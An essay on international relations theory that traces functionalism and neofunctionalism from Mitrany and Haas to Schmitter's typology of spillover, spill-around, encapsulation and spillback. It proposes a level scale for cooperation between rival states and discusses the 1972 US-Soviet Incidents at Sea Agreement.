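# Spillback, Spill-around and Encapsulation: What Becomes of Narrow Technical Cooperation

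## Why technical cooperation was expected to spread

Governments that distrust each other sometimes still cooperate on a narrow technical task, such as setting common rules for one industry or exchanging data on a shared hazard. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether such cooperation will spread to other subjects, gain authority over the governments that began it, stay as it was, or fall apart. The best-known answer comes from those who watched six West European countries put their coal and steel industries under common rules in the 1950s. They expected such cooperation to grow, a process they called spillover.

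Spillover is growth in both the scope and the level of cooperation. Scope is the range of subjects an arrangement covers. Level is how much authority it has over its members, from exchanging views to making binding and verified decisions. Either can grow without the other. A forum that adds ten subjects to its agenda but still makes no decisions has grown only in scope. Level alone grows when an inspectorate for a single chemical wins the right to enter factories unannounced.

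### From Mitrany to Haas

The expectation that technical cooperation would spread predates European integration. David Mitrany set it out in 1943 in *A Working Peace System*, the founding text of functionalism. He wanted governments to hand specific practical needs to specialised international organisations run by experts, and to let each organisation's task determine its form. As these organisations produced results, experts and beneficiaries would learn that the method worked and extend it to other uncontroversial needs. *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* (Hooghe and Marks, 2005) explains that the method required agreement on practical goals and abstention from power politics. Mitrany thought federal constitutions were too rigid for this purpose. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), he denied being a theorist, writing, "I do not represent a theory. I represent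 an anxiety." *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a later rereading of his work, identifies the weak point in his approach as too much faith in common needs, which implies that experts can settle political conflicts by debating them.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's technical starting point but brought politics back into the explanation. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) used the case of the European Coal and Steel Community to develop the theory now known as neofunctionalism, which holds that interest groups and officials push cooperation on one task into further tasks and stronger common institutions. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, describe the theory as a synthesis of Mitrany's ideas with the working methods of Jean Monnet, the French economic planner behind the Coal and Steel Community.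 In Haas's account, firms, trade unions, parties and civil servants support common institutions when they expect to gain from them, rather than out of goodwill, and they revise their view of their interests as they gain experience.

Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre", and he thought it would end in a new political community on top of the old states. Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, used a more cautious definition. It left out loyalties and specified no end point, which allowed for integration to deepen at one time and loosen at another.

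### Coal and steel as the model case

Monnet wanted to remove the risk of another war between France and Germany. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he tried federalism and military unification without success before he settled on coal and steel, the two industries that any future war would need. They add that both industries were in decline, so governments had painful adjustments to share. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, instead describe governments that feared shortages and French producers that wanted favourable access to German coal. Surplus coal became a crisis only in 1959.

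The Treaty of Paris of 1951 gave the Community an executive called the High Authority, a Council of Ministers to keep the High Authority in check, a court, and an assembly of national parliamentarians. The treaty required firms to publish their prices and outlawed price discrimination, most cartels and most subsidies. The High Authority could fine firms that broke the rules, and it could set production quotas if the Council declared a "manifest crisis". On paper, the Community combined a very narrow scope with a high level of authority.

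Six years later the same six governments signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community (EEC), a common market for whole economies. At the same time they founded a community for atomic energy. Neofunctionalists saw this as spillover from cooperation on coal and steel. They were encouraged when the EEC completed its customs union ahead of schedule and made progress on a common farm policy. Haas's 1961 article *International Integration* opened by stating that the nation-state was "in full retreat in Europe".

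### How spillover works

Schmitter (2002), in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, gives a compact statement of the mechanism. Philippe Schmitter was a student of Haas and later became the theory's main reviser. With coal and steel as the example, his account breaks down into five steps:

1. **Governments give a common body a limited task.** The six agree to run a common market in coal and steel.
2. **The task turns out to depend on other tasks.** Steel is heavy. If a railway charges more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, abolishing the tariff on steel achieves little.
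3. **Interest groups become dissatisfied.** Firms and unions that hoped to gain from the common market find it half finished. No single government can finish it for them, so they organise across borders and take their demands to the common institutions.
4. **Officials propose a wider remit.** The staff of the common body want larger powers, and they can assemble packages in which each government gets something for what it gives up.
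5. **Governments accept.** They would sooner extend the arrangement than lose what it has already delivered, so they concede new subjects and more authority. The new tasks have side effects of their own, and the sequence begins again.

Governments can begin this sequence without wanting a united Europe. According to Niemann and Schmitter (2009) in *Neofunctionalism*, Haas assumed that politicians take one decision at a time, often against a deadline and with a poor idea of the consequences. Whether they eventually accept the outcome depends heavily on how they bargain. Haas thought that ordinary diplomacy tends to end at the lowest common denominator. With a permanent mediator such as the High Authority, governments could trade concessions across related fields until each believed that it had gained, a result he called "upgrading common interests".

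Later writers distinguished three kinds of spillover by the source of the pressure. Functional spillover comes from the connections between tasks. For example, once the Community had decided to let people move freely across its internal borders, it needed common rules on visas and on its external border. Political spillover comes from national elites who turn to the common institutions. Lindberg argued that national civil servants who kept meeting in Community working groups got into the habit of looking for European solutions. Cultivated spillover comes from the common body's own staff. The European Commission, the executive of the EEC, courted interest groups and national officials and used their help to advance its plans.

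Scholars disagree about how automatic Haas thought spillover was. Niemann and Schmitter write that in 1958 he considered it more or less automatic, and he did predict a political community before the end of the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition. Ruggie and colleagues, who also include Schmitter, call the automatic reading a fallacy and stress that the theory contains no timetable. Their best evidence is a book Haas published in 1964, so both readings may be right about different years.

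The Coal and Steel Community, the theory's model case, fits the theory badly. Alter and Steinberg followed the Community through its fifty years and found that governments and firms regularly ignored its rules. Transport, the textbook example of a connected task, did create the pressure the theory predicts, because discriminatory railway rates continued to act as a hidden subsidy for local producers. Governments still rejected a proposal for a transport community. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were not complying with its price rules, and it let them depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 percent. Haas saw this as flexibility, while the economist William Diebold saw it as a sign that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. The Community's court then struck the concession down. During the 1959 coal crisis, Germany, France and Italy refused the High Authority's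 request for emergency powers.

Alter and Steinberg also point out that the EEC had weaker institutions than its predecessor. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold payments from those that disobeyed. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Commission could only bring a case against a government, and could win at most a declaration that the government had failed in its obligations. The move from coal and steel to the common market therefore only partly fits the definition of spillover, because scope grew enormously while level, on paper, fell.

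That finding weakens the claim that success in coal and steel drove the rest, but it does less harm to the broader claim that one arrangement prepared the way for another. Negotiators used the Treaty of Paris as their template for the common market and kept its procedure for preliminary rulings intact. Under that procedure, national courts refer questions of Community law to the European court, and it later became very important to the growth of European authority. The level of authority also fell less in practice than on paper, because the High Authority had rarely managed to use its powers.

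### Hoffmann's objection

Haas and Monnet both deliberately began with low politics, meaning technical and economic matters such as tariffs and farm prices. High politics covers security, sovereignty and power, or, as *High Politics and European Integration* defines it, whatever bears directly on the integrity of the state. Haas believed that international organisations solve problems best when governments can separate the task from questions of national power and status.

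A task can lose that separateness through politicization, when a technical matter becomes contested among political leaders and the public. Mitrany wanted to prevent this, but the early neofunctionalists expected it and thought it would help. Schmitter set out the expected sequence in *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration* (1969). Joint decisions become more controversial, a wider public takes an interest, the members adopt more ambitious goals, and people eventually shift their expectations and loyalties to the new centre. Hooghe and Marks consider this forecast half right. European integration became more controversial and its audience widened, but public support did not rise, and in some countries it has fallen since the early 1990s.

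Stanley Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) had already argued that the process would stop where security and sovereignty begin. Hoffmann was writing just after the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66, in which the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community. He contrasted the logic of integration that Haas had analysed with a logic of diversity. Integration by small steps assumes that a government can make up a loss on one issue with gains on another and come out ahead over time. Hoffmann accepted this for economic welfare, but argued that gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss on a vital interest. On such an interest, a government will prefer the certainty of relying on itself, even if it loses something by doing so.

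Hoffmann also expected governments to notice what was happening to them. Monnet's method treated sovereignty as an artichoke to be eaten leaf by leaf, but Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart and that governments become more watchful as the leaves come off. The method also depended on leaving the final goal vague. People who wanted a European superpower and people who wanted an end to power politics could both vote for lower tariffs, but a common defence policy could not satisfy both groups, and even agriculture raised the question of what integration was for. Success made this problem worse by moving the members on to subjects where the method did not work.

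The six governments had different relations with the superpowers and different ambitions abroad. Hoffmann warned that disagreement over such matters could spread to the economic subjects on which they had been getting along. High politics can thus damage existing cooperation as well as block further steps.

Niemann and Schmitter reasonably reply for the neofunctionalists that neither de Gaulle nor, later, Margaret Thatcher stopped European institutions from gaining tasks and authority in the longer run. Ruggie and colleagues point to the euro, which governments adopted after several times rejecting a common currency as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. What counts as high politics evidently changes, and Hoffmann was too firm in including money.

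The reply is weaker outside Western Europe. Schmitter lists the circumstances that made the region so favourable: all the members were democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, and another international organisation was looking after the region's external security. Haas tested his own theory on a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization, by coding more than forty years of its conventions on working conditions, and found few of the predicted effects. France and West Germany were old enemies, but by the 1950s they were no longer preparing to fight each other. Rivals that still arm against each other lack this condition, which kept high politics from obstructing cooperation in Europe, so Hoffmann's objection probably applies more strongly to them than to the six.

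Hoffmann then predicted that half-way arrangements like the Community "must either snowball or roll back". At first the Community did neither. Ruggie and colleagues recount that by the end of the 1960s, Lindberg and his co-author Stuart Scheingold judged that the EEC had achieved a good deal and then settled into a sluggish equilibrium. Haas later declared his own theory obsolescent. Neofunctionalists had a name for the growth of cooperation and could describe it in detail, but they had no names for cooperation that stalled, shrank, or spread without gaining authority until Schmitter began to supply them around 1970.

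## Schmitter's seven outcomes and how to tell them apart

*A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (Schmitter, 1970) names seven ways governments might respond when an arrangement they share disappoints them. Schmitter had been studying two Latin American trade arrangements, both of which later failed, so he needed terms for outcomes other than growth. The article made little impression at first. When he reissued much of its text in 2002, with revisions, he remarked that he knew of nobody who had ever used it.

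### Seven names for nine combinations

Scope and level can each grow, stay the same or shrink, and Schmitter insisted that the two "are by no means always covariant". This gives nine possible combinations, and he named seven of them.

| | Scope falls | Scope unchanged | Scope grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level grows | Retrench | Buildup | Spillover |
| Level unchanged | (no name) | Encapsulation | Spill-around |
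| Level falls | Spillback | (no name) | Muddle-about |

Spillover is the growth Haas described. In spill-around, governments cooperate on more subjects (scope) without conceding more authority (level). In encapsulation, an arrangement survives a crisis with marginal changes and keeps to its task. In spillback, both scope and level shrink, possibly to where they were when cooperation began.

An invented example may help explain the other three names, which are less familiar. Suppose three countries share a river and run a joint commission that publishes water quality readings.

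Buildup means that level grows while scope stays the same. The commission gains the power to order a factory to stop discharging waste, but it still deals only with water quality. Schmitter thought buildup was difficult for a young organisation, because nobody yet knows what it can handle. He considered it more attractive where a competent but encapsulated organisation already exists, and where changes in a single sector affect the members strongly but unequally.

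Retrench means level grows while scope shrinks. Suppose the commission has also taken on fishing and navigation, and quarrels over fish hold up everything else. The members remove both subjects from the commission's work and agree to set pollution limits by majority vote.

Muddle-about means that scope grows while level falls. The commission adds floods, tourism and hydropower to its agenda, but its decisions become recommendations that members can ignore. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010) restates Schmitter's definition, in which regional officials go on debating a variety of issues while the members reduce "their actual capacity to allocate values", that is, to decide who gets what.

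Muddle-about is easy to mistake for spillover, because the agenda gets longer in both. The founding of the EEC, neofunctionalists' favourite example of spillover, shows how much the classification depends on how one measures level. Judged by the treaties alone, it was muddle-about. But Schmitter's definition refers to actual capacity, and someone who counts only the powers in use would probably classify the founding as spill-around.

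In the table, "unchanged" includes small changes. Schmitter's diagram has a zone of indifference at its centre, the range of small changes that members tolerate without reopening the bargain. A commission that hires two more chemists is still encapsulated. A commission that takes on five new subjects and slightly more authority is a case of spill-around, because the extra authority lies inside the zone. Schmitter did not quantify the zone's width, and in practice an observer finds its edge only when a government demands a new negotiation.

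Small annual changes that nobody contests can also add up to a large change over ten years. Someone who compares each year with the one before will record encapsulation ten times, but may record buildup when comparing the last year with the first. Any claim about an outcome therefore needs to state the two dates being compared.

Stumpf's redrawing of the diagram has labels for growth in level alone (buildup) and growth in scope alone (spill-around), but none for a fall in only one of them. If only scope falls, members drop a subject and keep their common powers over the rest. The river commission might lose fishing but go on issuing binding orders on pollution. If only level falls, members keep the same subjects but have weaker common powers over them. This second case should have a name, because governments that resent a common body can quietly weaken it without closing any part of it. The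 Luxembourg compromise of 1966, after which the six member states in practice stopped outvoting each other on important national interests, comes close to this case.

Later writing blurs the table's distinctions somewhat. Schmitter and Lefkofridi (2015), in *Neo-Functionalism as a Theory of Disintegration*, define spillback as member states no longer wishing to deal with a policy at the supranational level. By this definition, losing a single policy counts as spillback, even if the common institutions keep all their authority over everything else. They also count a member's departure from the EU as spillback, which the table cannot show because a departure need not change scope or level for those who stay.

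Schmitter also changed the meaning of muddle-about. In 1970 it meant a longer agenda with weaker powers. In 2002 he used it for an attempt to survive a crisis without changing institutions, which is hard to distinguish from encapsulation. The 1970 meaning is more useful, because that outcome would otherwise have no name.

### From one crisis to the next

The table only classifies results. Behind it stands a model of how governments arrive at them, and the model runs on crises.

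Governments first set up a permanent institution to pursue some common objective. Its performance then disappoints them, either because of pressure from outside or because of what Schmitter calls contradictions, which are tensions that cooperation itself produces. He lists four:

- Members cannot be sure that the benefits will be roughly equal (equity).
- They cannot keep one subject separate from others for long (*engrenage*, the French word for the meshing of gears).
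- They cannot isolate their joint decisions from the world economy (externalization).
- As they trade more and learn more about each other, they become more sensitive to how well their partners are doing (envy).

Envy is the least expected of these. Closer contact and better information let each government see how much the others are gaining, even though they are supposed to help cooperation.

Disappointed governments reconsider how much they want to do together and how much authority to give up. Their separate strategies combine into a joint decision. That decision changes the institution, the interest groups around it and eventually the members themselves, and these changes shape the conditions the governments face in the next crisis. Schmitter calls each round a decisional cycle. In his model, the rounds need not move in one direction, and an arrangement can advance on one subject while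 retreating on another.

Schmitter sorts the cycles by how mature the arrangement is. In the initiation cycles, members are insecure and mistrust one another, so none of them is likely to push for spillover. Accidents and personalities matter a great deal at this stage, and he admits that the model predicts outcomes here very poorly. In the priming cycles, common rules and the benefits they distribute grow in importance until they begin to outweigh what individual governments want. In the transforming cycles, members have exhausted the economic possibilities and start to integrate their political systems. By 2002 he counted as many as five priming cycles in Europe. None had ended in encapsulation, and he doubted that the EU had yet entered a transforming cycle.

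Crises force the decisions and let an observer tell a stable arrangement from a dying one. An arrangement that responds to a crisis by reasserting what it was already doing has reached encapsulation, while one that no longer generates crises or responds to them has, in Schmitter's terms, disintegrated. Several years without a crisis are therefore weak evidence of encapsulation, and it is too early to tell which outcome a young arrangement will have if it has never faced a crisis.

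Schmitter also said what would count against the model. If a common institution gained or lost a role without any earlier rise in tension, the change would not be the functional consequence he describes. If one of the contradictions appeared and nobody reacted, the model's basic assumption would be false. These tests are hard to apply because some tension precedes nearly every decision that governments take together. The model's optimism about crises has held up less well. In *Transcending or Descending?*, Lefkofridi and Schmitter (2014) returned to the model during the euro crisis and discussed why that crisis might be less benign than Schmitter had originally supposed.

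### What drives the choice

Schmitter's model of the priming cycles has ten main variables. Five describe conditions in the member countries, measured as change since the last cycle, and five describe processes among the members as a group.

| Variable | What it measures | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size and power | How members rank against each other | Little change makes the benefits look fairer |
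| Transactions | Exchanges among members, compared with those outside | Growth encourages cross-border groups and a common identity |
| Internal pluralism | Number and freedom of interest groups | More pluralism also encourages groups and identity |
| Elite values | How far leaders' expectations of cooperation agree | Agreement makes cross-border associations easier to form |
| Outside dependence | Constraints that outsiders impose | Can push either way |
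| Fairness | Whether members think costs and benefits are in proportion | Mild unfairness favours expansion, severe unfairness favours retreat |
| Cross-border groups | Organisations that represent interests in several members | Help to overcome national resistance |
| Common identity | Whether participants find cooperation rewarding and grow loyal to it | Makes supportive coalitions easier to build |
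| Reform-mongering | Officials who promote policies before anyone demands them | Makes expansion more likely |
| International status | Whether members' standing seems to depend on the arrangement | Makes members readier to give it new tasks |

National conditions act mostly through the regional processes, which then shape each government's strategy. As a first guess, Schmitter assumed that governments add up these influences one at a time, as in a regression equation: S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅ + e, where S is how strongly a government favours expansion, x₁ to x₅ are the five regional processes, each b is the weight of one process, and e is everything the model leaves out.

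Schmitter suspected this equation was too simple. A strong sense of unfairness and slow growth of cross-border groups should together raise the chance of retreat by much more than their separate effects added up, so the equation would need another term that multiplies the two.

The effect of fairness is nonlinear. Governments satisfied with their share see no reason to change anything and eventually settle for encapsulation. Moderately dissatisfied governments tend to push for more, either by taking on new subjects or by giving the centre more resources to redistribute. If dissatisfaction grows beyond some point, governments pull back. Schmitter suggests that many of the other relationships are similarly nonlinear, because even welcome changes can provoke a defensive reaction when they come faster than governments can absorb them.

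This is reasonable psychology, but it makes the model difficult to test. Schmitter does not say where mild unfairness becomes severe, so someone could explain almost any outcome afterwards by moving the threshold. He concedes that there are few cases and that everything tends to change at once. Stumpf seems right to conclude that the theory is complex rather than parsimonious and that researchers cannot turn it into workable measurements. The list is best used as a guide to what to look at.

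Schmitter considers encapsulation the most probable choice in any given cycle. His hypothesis of natural entropy is that governments look for the solution that meets their minimum common objectives and then try to seal it off from further disturbance. The arrangement's clients and staff help them do this. Clients become satisfied with the service and do not want to risk it for something larger and less certain, while staff grow attached to their procedures.

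He also writes that spillover becomes the most likely strategy once the priming cycles are under way. The two statements are compatible, because most arrangements never get that far. Together, however, they make the theory hard to disprove, because any growth can be explained afterwards by saying that the priming cycles had begun, and any stagnation by saying that they had not. The theory is informative only if the variables in the table predict which arrangements will reach the priming stage.

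### What governments want and what they get

Schmitter defined the seven as strategies that a government chooses for its own commitments. The outcome an observer later records for the arrangement may differ from the strategy a government chose.

Suppose the river commission faces a crisis after a chemical spill. The downstream country wants it to take on fishing and issue binding orders. The midstream country wants it to take on fishing without new powers, and the upstream country wants no change. If the upstream country refuses to move, the outcome is encapsulation, though only one government wanted it. If it agrees to add fishing, the outcome is spill-around. Encapsulation can also happen when no government wants it, because one pressing for spillover and another pressing for spillback can block each other.

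Evidence for strategies has to come from proposals, negotiating records and participants' accounts, whereas evidence for outcomes comes from the rules and what officials do under them. Inferring one from the other is a common mistake, since a forum may never grow even if its members are dissatisfied with it.

Spillback, unlike growth in scope or level, needs no agreement among members. Schmitter observed that it typically begins when a single country defects and so brings the whole process to a halt. This matters most where there are only two members, since either can impose spillback on the other.

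Governments are not single actors either, although Schmitter's model treats them as such until the transforming cycles, when they can divide into ministries, parties and interest groups with separate strategies. In a note to the 1970 article, Schmitter reported that Leon Lindberg and Joseph Nye, another student of regional integration, had read a draft and objected that governments lose their unity earlier. Lindberg even argued, citing Haas's book on coal and steel, that rival strategies within one country are likely from the beginning. The book supports him, since firms, unions and parties in the same country had different reasons for wanting or opposing the Community.

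### When there is no common institution

Schmitter defines level as the authority of common institutions, and his model begins with governments that set up such an institution. Rival governments often don't. Their officials meet, exchange papers and perhaps install a telephone line, but there is no secretariat whose powers could grow or shrink. One could reasonably object that the scheme then has nothing to describe.

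The theory presupposes more than the democratic members and free cross-border groups that Schmitter counted among Western Europe's advantages. According to Schmitter and Lefkofridi, it also assumes that members voluntarily carry out common decisions, including those they voted against, and that experts in the capitals and in the common organisation agree on what the problem is and how to solve it. Schmitter also excluded any arrangement in which one member uses force to make the others comply. Violence over something else, such as his example of the "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, does not count against the theory. But rivals lack the mutual trust that force won't be used, and Schmitter thought this trust makes EU members worry less about who gains more.

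The objection seriously weakens Schmitter's predictions. Without a common staff there is no reform-mongering, and where citizens cannot organise freely there are few cross-border groups. A common identity is very unlikely between governments preparing for war with each other. That leaves only two of the five regional processes, fairness and international status. The model itself therefore implies that rivals will seldom reach spillover.

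The table applies more widely, because it requires only some measure of how many subjects an arrangement covers and how much authority it has. Lindberg (1970), in *Political Integration as a Multidimensional Phenomenon Requiring Multivariate Measurement*, defines political integration as nations regularly making and carrying out binding public decisions "by means of collective institutions and/or processes". This definition does not require a central body, so a habit of making binding decisions jointly would be enough. Lindberg contrasted integration with more traditional cooperation such as alliances. Most talks between rivals fall short of his definition, but a scale that starts at zero can still record them.

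Lindberg measured scope and decision-making separately. For scope, he proposed a checklist of about 22 external, economic, constitutional and sociocultural issue areas, which he compiled from earlier lists and tried out in seminars at the University of Wisconsin. For decision-making, he experimented with rankings from 0 to 6 and distinguished the stage of decision from the degree of decisiveness. The stage is how far governments act jointly in the process from raising a problem to carrying out a policy, and decisiveness is how much their joint action settles. Schmitter did not make this distinction, but it is helpful for studying cooperation between rivals, who may discuss a problem together from start to finish and still settle nothing.

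Simply counting issue areas gives tourism the same weight as defence. Lindberg therefore wanted to weight each area by its importance, and one method he suggested was to have expert judges divide 100 points among the areas. He also measured how closely experts agreed in their rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and got .899. The judges agreed closely, but they could still share the same errors if they had read the same books.

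Schmitter also tried ranking organisations by which of 44 institutional characteristics they had. He found the ranking reliable, but its intervals were too coarse to track one organisation's authority over time, which the table requires.

To measure scope, Schmitter preferred a suggestion of Nye's to Lindberg's checklist. The analyst lists each member's ministries and agencies in order of their political distance from the original task, then sees how far outward cooperation has reached. This distinguishes real growth in scope from a mere subdivision of the agenda, as when the same two ministries discuss the same problem under four headings.

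### Whether the theory travels

Schmitter meant his model to apply everywhere, with different values for the variables in different regions. Nye (1970), in *Comparing Common Markets*, was more sceptical about the original theory, which he thought reflected its origins in late-1950s Western Europe. Abdul Aziz Jalloh went further in unpublished work on Africa, concluding that Haas and Schmitter's earlier list of variables was both irrelevant and incomplete. Schmitter replied that he could imagine different weights for Africa but did not yet see the need for different variables. Niemann and Schmitter later conceded that neofunctionalism cannot provide a general theory for all settings.

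Schmitter and Lefkofridi point out in the theory's defence that it correctly predicted failure when scholars applied it to less favourable regions. It deserves credit for this, but a pessimist with no theory would have predicted the same, since most attempts at regional integration since 1945 have disappointed their founders.

*Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism* (Börzel and Risse, 2019) offers a broader test with more recent data. It compares regions around the world to see whether countries that trade heavily with their neighbours also build strong common institutions. Börzel and Risse measured trade by the share that stays within the region. They measured institutions by counting regional organisations and adding two scores for the authority of each, one for pooling, which covers such practices as majority voting, and one for delegation to bodies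 such as courts. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2, and in 2010 not even the EU scored above 1.

Börzel and Risse found little relationship between regional trade and the strength of regional institutions. Europe is the only region with both heavy regional trade and strong institutions. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America have strong institutions but little regional trade, while North America and East Asia have much trade but weak institutions. Trade is just one of Schmitter's variables, and a comparison of regions in a single year cannot refute a theory about change. But Börzel and Risse also looked at change. The authority of the West African, East African and Andean communities increased substantially without any earlier change in their regional trade, which is harder to explain with neofunctionalism.

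Their own explanation gives more weight to security and regime survival. African governments founded or revived regional organisations in the 1990s partly because civil wars were sending refugees and rebels across their borders. Shared danger can therefore produce common institutions where trade does not, which qualifies Hoffmann's claim that integration stops where security begins. This applies less to rivals, because much of the danger they face comes from each other, while the African governments mostly faced danger from elsewhere. Authoritarian governments also build regional organisations, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but it ranks among the lowest on pooling and delegation.

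Scores based on formal rules can mislead. The League of Arab States ranks among the world's strongest regional organisations by this measure because its members vote by majority on matters such as admission and the budget, and because an investment court can issue binding judgments. In practice, the League does little to bind its members on contentious matters. A level score should therefore reflect what an institution does on the subject in question.

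### A level scale for rivals

A score based on majority voting and courts would be zero for both a yearly meeting and a working emergency line. The scale below illustrates how one might draw finer distinctions near the bottom. It is not an established measure, and nobody has tested it.

| Level | Name | What the two governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact | They do not communicate on the subject |
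| 1 | Exchange of views | Officials meet and explain their positions |
| 2 | Standing channel | Designated offices can reach each other at any time |
| 3 | Shared tests | Both sides run the same tests and compare results |
| 4 | Self-reported limits | Each side accepts a limit and reports on its own compliance |
| 5 | Verified binding limits | Each side is bound by a limit and lets others check |

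The numbers show only the order of the steps. Moving from 4 to 5 is much harder for a government than moving from 1 to 2, because it means admitting inspectors whom a rival trusts. Governments can also skip steps.

To see how the scale works, imagine two rival states on either side of a busy strait. In year 1 they have a duty line for oil spills and no other cooperation. In year 4, after a tanker accident, they keep the line and start yearly talks on sea rescue, fish stocks and undersea cables. In year 8, after their navies clash, they disconnect the line and cancel every meeting except the one on oil spills.

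| | Oil spills | Sea rescue | Fish stocks | Cables | Scope | Highest level | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Year 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Year 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Scope is the number of subjects above zero, and the average covers only those subjects. Between years 1 and 4, scope rises from 1 to 4 while the highest level remains at 2, so the outcome is spill-around. The average drops from 2.0 to 1.25 because the new subjects started lower, and anyone relying on it would record muddle-about even though no subject has lost authority. The highest level can also mislead, since it may stay the same while all the other subjects decline. It is safer to keep the separate columns, as Lindberg did with his issue areas, and to check first what has happened to the subjects that were there before.

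The choice of dates matters just as much. From year 4 to year 8, scope falls from 4 to 1 and the highest level from 2 to 1, which is spillback. From year 1 to year 8, scope is unchanged and the highest level falls by one step, which puts the strait in one of the two cells Schmitter left unnamed. Someone who thought the loss of a duty line too small to matter would place that loss in the zone of indifference and call all eight years encapsulation.

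The strait also shows how little authority there is to lose near the bottom of the scale. Cooperation can fall at most two steps from level 2 and only one from level 1. Level 1 is an exchange of views, so a fall from it ends discussion of the subject. Muddle-about is therefore impossible from level 1, because it requires officials to discuss more subjects with less authority. If an arrangement is at level 1 on every subject, a general fall in level also takes those subjects off the agenda, so it can only be spillback.

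Governments lose little in such a spillback. Schmitter noted that they lose less by leaving an arrangement when it is young, because they have invested little in it and few people depend on its benefits. If two rivals cancel a yearly exchange of views, they lose a meeting, and they can hold another when relations improve. They lose more if they abandon verified limits, because the inspectors go home and each side can no longer see what the other is doing.

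## Encapsulation: cooperation that stays confined to its task

Most technical arrangements between governments keep doing their original job, sometimes for generations, without growing or collapsing. Schmitter considered this the normal result and thought the world had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of such self-contained service organisations. One example is the Universal Postal Union, whose rules for international mail go back to 1874.

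Schmitter wrote of "self-encapsulation" in a Spanish-language article on Central America in November 1969. Haas (1970) took up the idea in *The Study of Regional Integration*, remarking in a footnote that it "highlights the problem of identifying organizational success with progressive integration". Neofunctionalists had tended to treat an organisation that worked well as a sign that integration was advancing. But an organisation could meet all its targets, keep every member content and, for that very reason, never lead to anything else. In the same article Haas accepted a criticism from Joseph Nye and gave up his old definition of integration as a shift of loyalties.

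### What keeps an arrangement narrow

The simplest explanation for encapsulation, and the one Schmitter stressed, is that satisfied members leave the bargain alone. This is most likely when the task can be completed without cooperation in other areas. The common market in steel did not meet this condition because it depended on railway rates. An arrangement to prevent collisions at sea does, since adding an agreement on fishing would not make the ships any safer. If satisfaction is the explanation, nobody with influence should be asking to extend the cooperation.

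Officials can also keep a programme narrow by steering it away from controversy. Neofunctionalists expected the staff of common bodies to campaign for larger powers, but when the member states are rivals, officials have a reason not to. An official who proposes a wider remit attracts the attention of ministers and newspapers, who may ask why the country is cooperating with an adversary at all.

Governments sometimes limit cooperation to its original task on purpose. They restrict who attends meetings and what goes on the agenda, and they turn down even harmless additions to avoid setting a precedent. Some do this to keep politics from disrupting the cooperation, and others because they suspect that they will have to give something up if they agree to the next request.

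If members would lose a lot by leaving, that explains why an arrangement survives but not why it stays narrow. A member that would lose money, equipment or safety may stay for years while resenting the terms. An arrangement that takes almost no money or effort may survive because ending it would save almost nothing. Before crediting insulation for an arrangement's survival, one has to ask what members would have lost by leaving.

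### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In the 1960s the Soviet navy began to operate on all the oceans, and the two fleets harassed each other with mock attacks, searchlights and deliberate near misses. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called it a "running game of chicken". According to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Soviet destroyers hit the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in May 1967. Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, suggested that the United States consider letting its ships open fire.

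Washington instead proposed talks in April 1968. Moscow ignored the offer for two and a half years, even after one of its bombers crashed, killing the crew, while making passes at an American carrier. Once the talks began, they went quickly. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports two sessions of nine days each and credits the speed to practical discussion among naval staff.

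The main rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, are these:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid collision, and ships on surveillance do not endanger or embarrass the vessel they are watching.
- Ships stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close by.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards the other side's ships or shines lights on their bridges.
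- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet once a year to review the agreement.

The agreement's scope is very narrow, with no limits on the size or weapons of either fleet, but its level is higher than one would expect between enemies. The rules bind both sides, and each navy can verify the other's compliance by observation, without admitting inspectors, because any violation happens in view of the ship it affects.

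The first annual review took place in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) quotes the instructions that Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel gave the American delegation. They were not to brag or posture, and they were to show no interest in secrets, even if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers. Weinel also wanted them to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. He was cautious enough to forgo a chance to gather intelligence from Soviet naval officers.

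That meeting led to a protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. This technically widened the scope of cooperation, but the change was small and uncontested, and it falls well within Schmitter's zone of indifference.

### Did it work?

Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the number of incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, took the figure from an article by a retired American admiral, so it is best read as a rough estimate. During the same period, relations between the superpowers were improving and the United States was leaving Vietnam, where the war had brought the two fleets close together. The agreement probably caused a good part of the decline, but nobody can tell how much from these two numbers alone.

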